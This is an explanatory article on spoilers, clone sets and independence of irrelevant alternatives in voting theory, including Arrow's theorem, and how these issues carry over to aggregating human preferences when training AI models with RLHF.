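# Clones, Spoilers and Irrelevant Alternatives in Voting and in Learning from Human Preferences

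## How can an extra option change a group's choice?

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision, as an election does. A recurring problem is that adding an option can change the result even if that option doesn't win. The added option may have no chance of winning, or it may be nearly identical to an existing one. Since 2023, researchers have asked whether this problem also affects AI models, because developers train chatbots partly on people's comparisons of their answers, and that training also has to merge many preferences into one.

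The 1934 election for governor of Oregon is a political example. Charles Martin, the Democrat, won with 116,677 votes. Peter Zimmerman, a Republican state senator who ran as an independent, came second with 95,519, and Joe Dunne, the Republican nominee, came third with 86,923. So two Republicans took about 60% of the vote between them, and a Democrat with less than 39% became governor. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, open with this race and ask how a voting rule could keep similar candidates from blocking each other. (They also have Zimmerman losing the Republican primary to Dunne, but the returns of that primary do not list Zimmerman. Dunne won it with 30% of the vote in a field of five.)

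An alternative is any one of the options on offer, and a spoiler is a losing alternative whose presence changes which other alternative wins. Zimmerman trailed Martin by 21,158 votes. If Dunne had stayed out and all 86,923 of Dunne's voters had still voted, choosing between Zimmerman and Martin, Zimmerman would have needed 54,041 of them, or about 62%, to win. If Zimmerman had stayed out instead, Dunne would have needed about 66% of Zimmerman's voters. Either candidate may have been a spoiler, but nobody can check because the ballots recorded only first choices.

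Oregon may have had a spoiler in 1934, but the two Republicans, Zimmerman and Dunne, were almost certainly not clones. A clone set is a set of alternatives that every voter ranks next to one another, with no outsider between them. Zimmerman and Dunne would form one only if no voter in Oregon ranked Martin between them, which the history makes very hard to believe. Herzig (1963), in *The Oregon Commonwealth Federation*, describes Zimmerman as a progressive Republican and an officer of the State Grange, a farmers' organisation that campaigned for public electric power. The State Federation of Labor endorsed Zimmerman, and most of its rank and file were Democrats, some of whom presumably preferred Martin to Dunne. Martin was a retired general and a former Republican, and may well have been the second choice of many Dunne voters. Three weeks before the vote, the Heppner Gazette-Times (1934),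 an Oregon newspaper, reported that Republicans were concentrating on a drive to "beat Zimmerman". It also reported that Willis Mahoney, whom Martin had defeated for the Democratic nomination, was helping the Zimmerman campaign. A shared party label is therefore weak evidence that voters see two candidates as interchangeable.

Sometimes people add a similar candidate on purpose. Berker and colleagues mention that the economist Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced the idea of a clone set in 1987, once won a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. Tideman received 13 votes, the opponent 12 and the friend 11. The effect of adding a clone depends on the voting rule. Under a rule that elects the candidate with the fewest last-place rankings, a clone can help the original because the two also split those rankings.

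### Four ways to read the same rankings

A profile, the full list of everyone's rankings of the alternatives, helps show how an extra alternative can affect a group's choice. In the invented profile below, 100 annotators (people who compare a model's responses to produce training data) rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same question.

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
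| 45 | A, C, B |
| 15 | B, A, C |
| 15 | B, C, A |
| 7 | C, A, B |
| 18 | C, B, A |

Plurality, the rule Oregon used, counts only first places. A has 45, B has 30 and C has 25, so A wins.

A pairwise count compares two alternatives by how many people rank each above the other. The 45 annotators in the first row and the 15 in the second put A above C, so A beats C by 60 to 40. A also beats B by 52 to 48, and C beats B by 70 to 30. The majority margin is the winner's count minus the loser's: 20 for A over C, 4 for A over B and 40 for C over B. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other alternative head to head.

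The Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, adds up an alternative's head-to-head support against each of the others. A gets 52 + 60 = 112, C gets 40 + 70 = 110, and B gets 48 + 30 = 78. (Giving two points for each first place and one for each second place produces the same totals.) The score can also be an average, which is 56% for A, 55% for C and 39% for B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses the average, which it defines as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn competitor.

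All of these methods choose A, but they rank the other responses differently. Plurality puts C last, whereas Borda puts C only two points behind A. The methods also differ in how a new alternative can affect their results. Suppose a fourth response is added and every voter ranks the first three as before. The count between A and C stays at 60 to 40. The plurality totals can change, because the new response may take first places from A but not from C. The Borda totals will change, because each response gains a point from every voter who ranks it above the new one, and A and C may gain different amounts. Later sections add copies of B to this profile and calculate the new results.

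Pairwise majorities can't always settle a group's choice, because a Condorcet winner need not exist. An example from Berker and colleagues, with the letters changed, has twelve voters. Five rank P first, then Q, then R. Four have the order Q, R, P, and three have R, P, Q. P beats Q by 8 to 4, Q beats R by 9 to 3, and R beats P by 7 to 5. Each alternative loses to one of the others, a pattern called a majority cycle.

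P wins under plurality here, with five first places to Q's four and R's three. If Q is removed, the four voters who ranked Q first move to R, and R beats P by 7 to 5. Q is therefore a spoiler. It is not a clone of P or R, because at least one voter ranks R between P and Q and another ranks P between Q and R. Adding a clone can also change the winner. Suppose Q stays and P gains a clone. Every voter ranks the two clones side by side, but three of P's five supporters prefer one and two prefer the other, so Q wins with four first places.

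A better rule than plurality could deal with the twin, but the cycle is a problem for any rule that follows the majority when only two alternatives are left. Whichever of the three alternatives the rule elects, one of the losers beats the winner head to head, so removing the other loser would change the result. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the next section explains, generalizes this sort of difficulty.

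### How a model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and on example answers. They give it a prompt, such as a user's question, and collect two responses. An annotator picks the better one. Sometimes the annotator ranks a longer list instead, and the developers split the ranking into pairs. Repeating this many times produces a large dataset in which each entry contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

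The next step is to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r(y)$ and $r(y')$:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

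Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). In practice they minimise a sum with one term for each comparison, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the one that lost:

$$\sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

The term is about 0.13 if the preferred response already leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2, so correcting the second kind of pair can reduce the total much more. The reward model is normally a neural network, and it has to give sensible scores to new responses as well as those annotators saw.

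The 100 annotators prefer A to C by 60 to 40, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and C to B by 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. In a Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, so A should beat B at 3.5 to 1, or by about 78 to 22, but the actual count is 52 to 48. No three scores can reproduce all three counts, so the fit has to be a compromise between them, and collecting more comparisons from the same population would not help.

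That compromise is where statistics turns into something like voting. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard methods treat conflicting judgments as noisy readings of a single shared truth. If the annotators made random slips about a scale on which they all agreed, this would be a reasonable approach. If they actually want different things, the fitted scores settle a disagreement, and some rule for settling it is hidden inside the fitting procedure. (The rule turns out to be a close relative of Borda's, which a later section on reward models takes up.)

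The last step is to train the language model against the reward model. Write $\pi$ for the new model, regarded as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the model the developers started from. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the new model's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker. In the ideal case, the solution gives each response a new probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$.

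Because of the exponential, a small error in the scores can have a large effect on the final model. Suppose a distortion in the data gives one response an undeserved lead of 0.1 over another. Training then multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 10, and by nearly 150 when $\beta$ is 50. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow large in the final model.

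### Voters, alternatives and near-copies

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) describe how RLHF corresponds to an election. The annotators are the voters, and the RLHF algorithm is the voting rule. Its output is a reward function, which scores every alternative, whereas an election only has to name a winner. An alternative can be defined in several ways. The simplest is a single response, as in the example above. Since real datasets cover many questions, it could also be a question together with its answer. And since language models usually write the answers, it could be the model that wrote them. A copy would be a reworded answer under the first definition and a slightly altered model under the last.

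The correspondence is incomplete because annotators do not submit full rankings. Procaccia and colleagues model the data as a series of pairs, each judged by a randomly chosen annotator. These judgments give an estimate of the pairwise counts but do not reveal the full profile of rankings. For example, if we replace 15 of the annotators who rank the responses A, C, B and all 15 who rank them B, C, A with 15 who rank C, A, B and 15 who rank B, A, C, the pairwise counts and Borda scores stay the same. But C now has 40 first places against 30 each for A and B, and would win under plurality. A training method that receives only pairwise comparisons cannot tell these two populations apart. So Oregon's kind of vote-splitting, in which similar candidates divide the first places, does not carry over directly to ordinary RLHF. Any harm from copies there must come through the pairwise comparisons.

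Copies are easier to produce with a language model than in an election. A new candidate for governor must be a real person willing to run, and voters can usually tell that person apart from the others. Getting another response only requires sampling the model again. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer to a given prompt, so repeated sampling produces the same substance with different wording, a reordered explanation or added padding. The number of versions of an answer in the dataset therefore depends heavily on how developers sampled and filtered, which may have nothing to do with how much people like the answer. Prompts can cluster too. Procaccia and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, where crowdworkers could talk to the model about any topic that interested them.

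This can happen without bad intentions, but it is also easy for people to influence a result on purpose. Berker and colleagues mention an organisation voting on drafts of its guiding principles, where anyone can submit a near-duplicate of an existing draft. They also mention public rankings of AI models, where a developer can enter a second version of a model after a little extra training.

Developers can often find exact duplicates and merge them before training. Near-duplicates are harder to handle because somebody has to decide what "near" means. The definition of a clone set doesn't help, since it refers only to how people rank the alternatives, and with sparse comparisons nobody has those rankings. Procaccia and colleagues therefore call two responses approximate clones when they are close by some measure of distance and all annotators value them about equally. For texts, they suggest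 the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. Swapping one adjective for a synonym would typically produce approximate clones. The second condition is needed because deleting the word "not" might also move a text only a short distance, but annotators would be unlikely to value the two versions equally.

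## What does independence of irrelevant alternatives require?

A spoiler can still decide an election under a voting rule that is unaffected by clones, because a spoiler need not resemble any other candidate. A stricter requirement is that no losing alternative should ever affect the choice between two others. People usually call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, but they use the name for at least three separate conditions, and a rule can satisfy one while violating another.

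### Three conditions that share a name

Arrow's IIA holds the list of alternatives fixed and lets people's opinions change. Kenneth Arrow introduced it in 1951, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the version that has since become standard. Let $R$ and $R^*$ be two profiles over the same alternatives, let $f$ be the rule that turns a profile into a group ranking, and write $|_{\{x,y\}}$ for the part that concerns only $x$ and $y$. Then for every pair $x$, $y$:

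$$R|_{\{x,y\}} = R^*|_{\{x,y\}} \;\Longrightarrow\; f(R)|_{\{x,y\}} = f(R^*)|_{\{x,y\}}$$

If nobody changes how they rank $x$ against $y$, the group's ranking of $x$ and $y$ must stay the same, even if people change how they rank the other alternatives.

The Borda score violates this condition. In the earlier example with 100 annotators, A had 112 points and C had 110. Suppose three of the fifteen annotators who rank the responses B, C, A change to C, B, A. They still prefer C to A, so A's majority over C stays at 60 to 40. But C gains three points and B loses three, so C overtakes A by 113 to 112.

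The contraction condition holds people's preferences fixed and shrinks the menu. Write $c(S)$ for whatever the chooser (a person or a group) selects from a menu $S$. Then:

$$x \in c(S) \text{ and } x \in T \subset S \;\Longrightarrow\; x \in c(T)$$

One condition requires that if $x$ is a best choice from a menu, it remains a best choice when other options are removed. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) lists several names for this condition: contraction consistency, the Chernoff axiom, Amartya Sen's property α and, again, independence of irrelevant alternatives. John Nash needed a similar condition in the theory of bargaining. If two people settle on an agreement, ruling out some of the agreements they rejected should not change the settlement. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) describes the condition as crucial to the classical derivation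 of Nash's solution and as the source of enormous discussion.

Sensible people sometimes violate the contraction condition. In an example from Sen, a polite guest declines the last apple in a basket but takes one when there are two. The guest chooses "take this apple" from the larger set of options but not from the smaller one, because taking it is impolite only when no other apple is left.

Luce's IIA, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, concerns choices that involve chance. It requires the ratio of two probabilities to be the same on every menu that contains both alternatives:

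$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}$$

Someone who picks tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and juice 10% should, when the juice runs out, pick tea two-thirds of the time and coffee one-third. (The Bradley–Terry model has the form that this condition implies for menus of two. What happens on longer menus is the subject of a later section.)

| Condition | What stays fixed | What changes | What must not change |
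|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's IIA | The alternatives, and everyone's view of x against y | People's views of other alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y |
| Contraction condition | Everyone's preferences | The menu gets shorter but keeps the chosen alternative | The choice |
| Luce's IIA | The chooser's tastes | The menu | The ratio of the probabilities of x and y |

A rule can satisfy the contraction condition or Luce's IIA and still violate Arrow's IIA. Suppose developers compute Borda scores once, over all the responses they have, and then always pick the highest-scoring response still available. Deleting a loser cannot affect the choice, since the scores are fixed, so the contraction condition holds. If the developers instead pick at random in proportion to those scores, Luce's IIA holds too, with odds of 112 to 110 between A and C whether or not B is available. Arrow's IIA fails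 in both cases, because the scores of A and C still depend on how the annotators rank B.

Suppose a group reruns plurality on each menu it faces. The choice then depends only on how people rank the alternatives on that menu, which is very nearly how Arrow originally stated the condition. But the contraction condition can still fail. In the twelve-voter cycle of the previous section, plurality elects P from P, Q and R, but R from P and R alone, although no voter has changed their opinion.

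Luce's IIA can fail even when every individual is consistent. Each of the 100 annotators has a fixed ranking of the three responses and so satisfies the contraction condition. When they choose between A and C, 60 choose A and 40 choose C, a ratio of 1.5. When B is also available, 45 choose A and 25 choose C, a ratio of 1.8. B takes 15 first places from each of the others, which raises the ratio because C started with fewer.

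### Arrow's dead candidate

Arrow is partly responsible for the confusion. To motivate the condition, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have cast their ballots, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on voters' preferences for the dead candidate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is natural to imagine that everyone's preferences stay the same in this story and only the set of candidates shrinks, which would make it an example of the contraction condition. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mixed up two conditions, and Bordes and Tideman argued in 1991 that he had not.

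The example works if we read it as comparing the ballots the voters cast with a second set that differs only in where some voters placed the dead candidate. If the choice among the survivors differs between the two sets, it depends on preferences about someone who cannot serve, which violates Arrow's IIA. But the example cannot establish that whoever was winning before the death should still win afterwards, which is what people who cite Arrow's IIA against spoilers usually have in mind.

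In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) avoid the ambiguity by separating two versions of Arrow's condition. The first compares only elections with the same candidates. The second also compares elections with different candidates, so it applies directly when a candidate joins or leaves a race.

Paramesh Ray distinguished several of these conditions in a 1973 paper. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) quotes Ray's view that Luce's version "falls in a different category altogether" because it is about probabilities, but then proves that it is connected to the contraction condition, under which an alternative that might be chosen from a long menu might also be chosen from a shorter one that includes it. Choice probabilities satisfy Luce's condition exactly when the alternatives with any chance of being chosen are the best ones under some fixed preference,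 and the probabilities used to break ties on a short menu are the conditional probabilities from a longer one. This result does not link Luce's condition to the one Arrow's theorem needs, which restricts how a group's ranking may respond when its members change their preferences.

### Arrow's theorem

The theorem is about rules that take a profile of rankings from a finite number of people and produce a group ranking of three or more alternatives. It has five conditions:

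- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the answer is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the group ranks $x$ above $y$.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preference on every pair, in every profile, is also the group's.
- Arrow's IIA.

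No rule satisfies all five.

Pairwise majority satisfies every condition on the list except social ordering, a failure Condorcet had already found in 1785. Suppose three people rank the alternatives A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they cannot be combined into a ranking. Arrow's IIA still holds, because the result for each pair depends only on how people rank that pair. For example, if the rankings change to B, A, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A, nobody's preference between A and C has changed, and the majority still prefers C to A. B now beats both of the others, so the majority preferences give the ranking B, C, A.

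*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) examines whether another way of deciding each pair would avoid the circle, by checking every possibility for three people with strict rankings of three alternatives. There are 216 profiles and six rankings to assign to each, which makes $6^{216}$ possible rules, more than $10^{168}$. Arrow's IIA and weak Pareto reduce these to eight. Together, the two conditions require the rule to treat every pair of alternatives alike, and to reverse its result on a pair if everyone reverses their preference. Weak Pareto settles the cases where all three people agree. In the remaining cases one person disagrees with the other two. There are six such cases, which form three sets of opposites, and choosing the result for one case fixes the result for its opposite. This leaves three free choices between two results, and so eight rules.

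Three of the eight rules are dictatorships, one for each person. Another is majority rule, and another is "minority rule", which sides with the lone dissenter. Both fail because of the cycle above. The last three each contradict one particular person unless everybody agrees, and they fail on other profiles. Suppose the rule contradicts the first person, and the three people rank the alternatives CBA, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. The first person puts C above B and B above A, but somebody disagrees each time, so the group puts B above C and A above B. Everyone puts C above A, so the group does too, which completes a cycle. The other two rules fail in the same way with the people's roles swapped, so only the dictatorships remain.

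With six people there are more than two billion such rules, so the general case needs an argument. D'Antoni gives one for strict rankings, and *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends the approach to rankings with ties. For a newcomer, the quickest proof to follow is probably the first one in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005). It assumes all the conditions except non-dictatorship and then shows that one voter is a dictator.

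If every person ranks B either first or last, the group must also rank B first or last, even if people are evenly split. Suppose instead that the group ranks some A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some C. Now suppose everyone who doesn't already prefer C to A moves C above A. Because B is at one end of each ranking, they can do this without changing how anyone ranks A against B or B against C. By Arrow's IIA, the group still ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, and therefore A at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so by weak Pareto the group must rank C strictly above A, which is a contradiction.

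Next, everyone starts by ranking B last, so the group ranks B last too. People then move B to first place one at a time, in a fixed order. After the last person's move, everyone ranks B first, and so does the group. At some point, therefore, one person, called the pivot, makes a move that lifts B off the bottom of the group's ranking, and by the previous step B has to jump straight to the top.

The pivot decides between A and C. Suppose the pivot ranks A above B and B above C. Everyone ahead of the pivot in the line keeps B first, everyone behind keeps B last, and all of them may order A and C however they like. Each person now ranks A and B in the same order as just before the pivot's move, when the group ranked B last, so the group puts A above B. Each person ranks B and C in the same order as just after the move, when the group ranked B first, so the group puts B above C. The group therefore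 puts A above C. This holds however the others rank A and C, so by Arrow's IIA the group puts A above C in any profile where the pivot does. The same reasoning covers every pair that does not include B.

That leaves pairs such as A and B. Repeating the argument with C in the role of B shows that some voter dictates between A and B. That voter must be the pivot, because the pivot changed the group's ranking of A and B while every other voter's ranking stayed the same.

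Arrow's proof depends on IIA, which lets a verdict about one pair carry over from one profile to any other in which every voter ranks that pair the same way. The proof can then combine verdicts taken from different profiles. Majority rule can produce pairwise verdicts that form a cycle and so don't fit into a single ranking. The proof shows that, under Arrow's other conditions, any rule that decides pair by pair will also produce such verdicts for some profile unless one person decides everything.

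### From Arrow's theorem to spoilers

The theorem assumes a fixed list of alternatives, whereas spoiler effects arise when an alternative is added or removed. Applying the theorem to spoilers therefore takes a short extra argument.

Suppose a voting rule names a single winner for every menu, using only the voters' rankings of what is on that menu. Suppose also that it has no spoilers, meaning that removing losers never changes the winner (the contraction condition). We can then build a group ranking by putting $x$ above $y$ whenever $x$ would win a contest between the two. This ranking satisfies Arrow's IIA by construction. It cannot contain a cycle, because the winner of any menu of three must also win both of its two-way contests. If the rule respects unanimity, Arrow's theorem then applies and the rule has a dictator. So every ranked voting rule that picks a definite winner, respects unanimity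 and has no dictator has a spoiler in some profile with three or more alternatives.

This argument requires the rule only to pick a winner, not to rank all the candidates, so it applies equally to elections that fill only one office. Rules that choose by lottery are different, and a later section covers them.

The "some profile" in the theorem may be a rare one, though. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, gives a short proof that when there is a Condorcet winner, deleting losers does not change the result under a rule that always elects it, because an alternative that beats all the others also beats whichever of them are left. In the original profile of 100 annotators, A is the Condorcet winner, so neither B nor C can be a spoiler under such a rule. Spoilers occur under these rules only when the full menu has no Condorcet winner, and how often that happens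 is an empirical question.

### Ways out and what they cost

Giving up any one of Arrow's conditions avoids his impossibility result. Most people don't want to give up non-dictatorship or weak Pareto, so the serious proposals focus on the other three conditions or ask voters for more than a ranking.

The oldest proposal restricts the profiles. Suppose three bears must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa ranks hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks cold, warm, hot; and Baby ranks warm, hot, cold. These rankings are single-peaked, meaning that on a scale from cold to hot, each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the porridge less the further it moves from that temperature in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences on the same scale, pairwise majority always gives a proper ranking, with the median person's favourite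 at the top. For the bears, the ranking is warm, hot, cold.

The restriction excludes Condorcet's cycle, for example. Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of A, B and C makes all three of the cycle's rankings single-peaked. Whichever alternative is in the middle, some voter ranks it last, and a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three alternatives last.

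This way out requires grounds for expecting single-peaked preferences before the vote. Such preferences are plausible for a tax rate or a thermostat setting, but chatbot answers can differ in accuracy, length and tone, and people who agree on which answer is longest may still disagree about how much length matters. The 100 annotators' preferences aren't single-peaked, because each of the three responses is somebody's last choice, yet pairwise majority still ranks the responses A, C, B. So single-peakedness is enough to prevent a cycle but isn't necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings a group's preferences closer to a single scale, which is more encouraging for committees than for annotators who never meet.

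Arrow later defended the demand for a ranking by arguing that a collective choice shouldn't depend on the path by which the group reaches it. In the three-person cycle, it does. If the group first votes on A against B and on B against C, and then on the two winners, it ends with A. If it starts with A against C and B against C, it ends with B. Charles Plott showed that a group can avoid this without a full ranking. Strict preference has to be transitive, but indifference does not, so the group may be indifferent between $x$ and $y$, and between $y$ and $z$, while preferring $x$ to $z$.

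Sen found a rule that satisfies this weaker demand along with the rest of Arrow's conditions. But Allan Gibbard proved that every such rule creates an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way when they all agree, and each of whom can stop the group from preferring $x$ to $y$ by preferring $y$ to $x$. If the oligarchy includes everybody, the group can rank one alternative above another only when nobody objects, so a group with real disagreements would declare nearly everything a tie.

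*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) gets rid of the vetoes by weakening Arrow's IIA as well. One of the rules it studies puts $x$ above $y$ only if $x$ beats $y$ by a majority and everything that beats $x$ also beats $y$. The resulting choices don't depend on the path, and nobody is a dictator or has a veto, but the group becomes less decisive. In the three-person cycle, A beats B, but C beats A and doesn't beat B, so A does not rank above B. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so the three alternatives tie.

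Other rules, such as Borda's, give up Arrow's IIA and keep a full ranking. The usual complaint is that this invites strategic voting, as the earlier example shows. The three annotators who moved C above B may really have preferred B, and under Borda's rule their false report would turn a win for A into a win for C, which they prefer to A. The political theorist Iain McLean thinks this is reason enough to insist on IIA. Gerry Mackie objects that "irrelevant" is the wrong word for much of what the condition excludes. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, agrees that the condition rules out spoilers and vote-splitting but considers it stronger than necessary for that purpose. A later section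 covers his argument.

The remaining way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to collect ratings. Suppose each person gives every alternative a grade, such as "good" or "poor", and the group ranks the alternatives by their median grades. With an odd number of people, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. It meets independence because the order of $x$ and $y$ depends only on their grades. Arrow left out such information in 1951, and acknowledged in a 2012 interview that grading changes the nature of voting.

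But the grades have to mean the same thing from one person to the next. Sen showed that the impossibility remains if we have numbers for the strength of each person's preferences but no way to compare them between people. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a voting method based on median grades, argue that a common language of grades is enough. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if people may differ widely in where they set their thresholds for a grade, a profile of grades contains no more information than a profile of rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

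The grades also have to mean the same thing from one menu to the next, and this matters more for spoilers. Suppose ten people rate the responses J, K and L from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Six of them give J 10, K 8 and L 0. The other four give K 10, J 3 and L 0. K wins with 88 points to J's 72. If L is removed and people keep their ratings, K still wins. But people often rate options relative to each other, giving the best one 10 and the worst one 0. If all ten do that without L, J wins with 60 points to K's 40. L was then a spoiler, although nobody changed their mind about J or K. Whether ratings satisfy IIA therefore depends partly on how people use the scale, and no formula for combining the ratings can guarantee it.

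### Two weaker conditions that some rules meet

Ranked voting cannot satisfy full independence, so theorists have looked for weaker conditions that it can satisfy. One of these, independence of Smith-dominated alternatives, covers only alternatives that are clearly out of contention. It requires that removing any alternative outside the Smith set leaves the winner unchanged. The Smith set is the smallest group of alternatives whose members each beat every alternative outside it head to head. It contains only the Condorcet winner when there is one, and all three alternatives in a three-way cycle.

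Borda's rule fails this test too. After the three annotators change their rankings, A still beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 60 to 40, so A is the only member of the Smith set. But Borda's rule elects C, with 113 points to A's 112. Without B, A wins by 60 to 40, so B changes the result even though it loses to both A and C.

Under a rule that satisfies the condition, only members of the Smith set can be spoilers, so an election with a Condorcet winner has no spoilers. But the condition gives no protection within a cycle, because every candidate in the cycle belongs to the Smith set.

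Peyton Young's local independence of irrelevant alternatives also applies inside cycles. For rules that produce a full ranking, it requires that the order within any unbroken stretch of the ranking depend only on how people compare the alternatives in that stretch. In particular, removing the first-place or last-place alternative must not reorder the rest.

The Kemeny rule has this property. It selects the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences across all voters. In the twelve-voter cycle, eight voters prefer P to Q, nine prefer Q to R, and five prefer P to R. The ranking P, Q, R therefore agrees with 8 + 9 + 5 = 22 of the 36 preferences. The next best, Q, R, P, agrees with 20, so P, Q, R is the Kemeny ranking.

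If R drops out, P stays ahead of Q, by 8 votes to 4. If P drops out, Q stays ahead of R, by 9 to 3. In general, candidates in an unbroken stretch of a Kemeny ranking keep their order when the others drop out, because reordering the stretch affects only the comparisons inside it. If another order of the stretch agreed with more preferences, using it would improve the whole ranking, so the original could not have been the best. If Q drops out, however, R beats P by 7 to 5 and the two change places, so Q is a spoiler under the Kemeny rule, just as it was under plurality. Local independence does not cover this case because P and R were not next to each other in the ranking.

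The Kemeny rule also satisfies independence of Smith-dominated alternatives, since it ranks the whole Smith set above everything else, and the order within the set then depends only on its members. Neither condition guarantees independence of clones, because the Kemeny rule meets both and is not independent of clones. A clone of P, for example, would beat Q and lose to R just as P does, so it would join the Smith set and would not be covered by independence of Smith-dominated alternatives.

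## Which voting rules are unaffected by clones?

Protection against copies requires a separate axiom. Tideman (1987) proposed one in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, and Zavist and Tideman (1989) stated it exactly in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*. A clone set is a set of alternatives that every voter ranks next to one another. It must have at least two members, and it must leave out at least one alternative because the full set of alternatives would otherwise always count as a clone set.

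Write $W(S)$ for the winner, or the tied winners, when the menu is $S$. Let $c$ belong to a clone set $C$, and suppose $c$ drops out while everyone ranks the remaining alternatives as before. Independence of clones has two clauses. The clause for the clone set is:

$$W(S) \cap C \neq \emptyset \iff W(S \setminus \{c\}) \cap C \neq \emptyset$$

The clause for any outsider $y$ is:

$$y \in W(S) \iff y \in W(S \setminus \{c\})$$

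So removing $c$ from the ballot does not change whether some clone wins, or whether any particular outsider wins. These conditions do not determine which clone should win.

Zavist and Tideman justify the axiom with a spatial picture. Suppose each candidate has a location in a space of attributes, and voters prefer candidates closer to their own ideal. If several candidates share a location, nobody will rank a candidate from another location between them. The number of candidates at a location should not affect which location wins.

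Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, describe a robot that must cross a shallow stream. Several algorithms vote on whether it should put on rain boots and wade or walk to a bridge. Listing "left boot first" and "right boot first" separately turns wading into two plans, but that is no reason for the robot to change its route.

### Why the axiom is weaker than a ban on spoilers

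If a rule always picks a single winner, treats all alternatives alike, and never changes its choice when a loser drops out, it is also independent of clones. When a losing clone drops out, the winner stays the same. Suppose instead that the winner $c$ is a clone, and that an outsider $z$ wins once $c$ drops out. Let $d$ be another member of the clone set. Removing every other loser from the election without $c$ shows that $z$ beats $d$. Removing every loser except $z$ from the original election shows that $c$ beats $z$. But every voter ranks $c$ and $d$ the same way relative to $z$, so a rule that treats alternatives alike must also choose $d$ over $z$. This is a contradiction, so the new winner must be another clone.

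The reverse does not hold. In the twelve-voter cycle of the first section, Q is a spoiler under plurality but not a clone, so the axiom does not apply. This weakness also makes the axiom achievable. Zavist and Tideman describe the axiom as a weakening of consistency across menus, which no practical rule can satisfy because of majority cycles.

Any voting rule can be made independent of clones by finding the clone sets, holding a vote within each one, deleting all but the winner, and then applying the rule to the remaining candidates. Tideman found this unsatisfying because a tiny change in the votes can determine whether candidates count as clones, and so change the result. In an election with a million voters, if a single voter ranked an outsider between two clones, the two would no longer count as clones. Both would then stay in the election, and someone else might win. A better rule would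 count votes in a way that clones don't affect, so it wouldn't need to search for them.

### Splitting, teaming and crowding

Plurality fails because clones split votes. In Tideman's school election, suppose everyone who voted for his opponent ranked the opponent's best friend second, and vice versa. Tideman's supporters had to rank the two friends next to each other, so the friends form a clone set. If either friend withdraws, the other beats Tideman 23 to 13.

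Approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, can fail in the same way. If everyone in the class had voted for only one candidate, the result would have been the same as under plurality. Tideman points out that approval voting is unaffected by clones in a stricter sense, where every voter is indifferent between them, because anyone who approves of one should then approve of them all.

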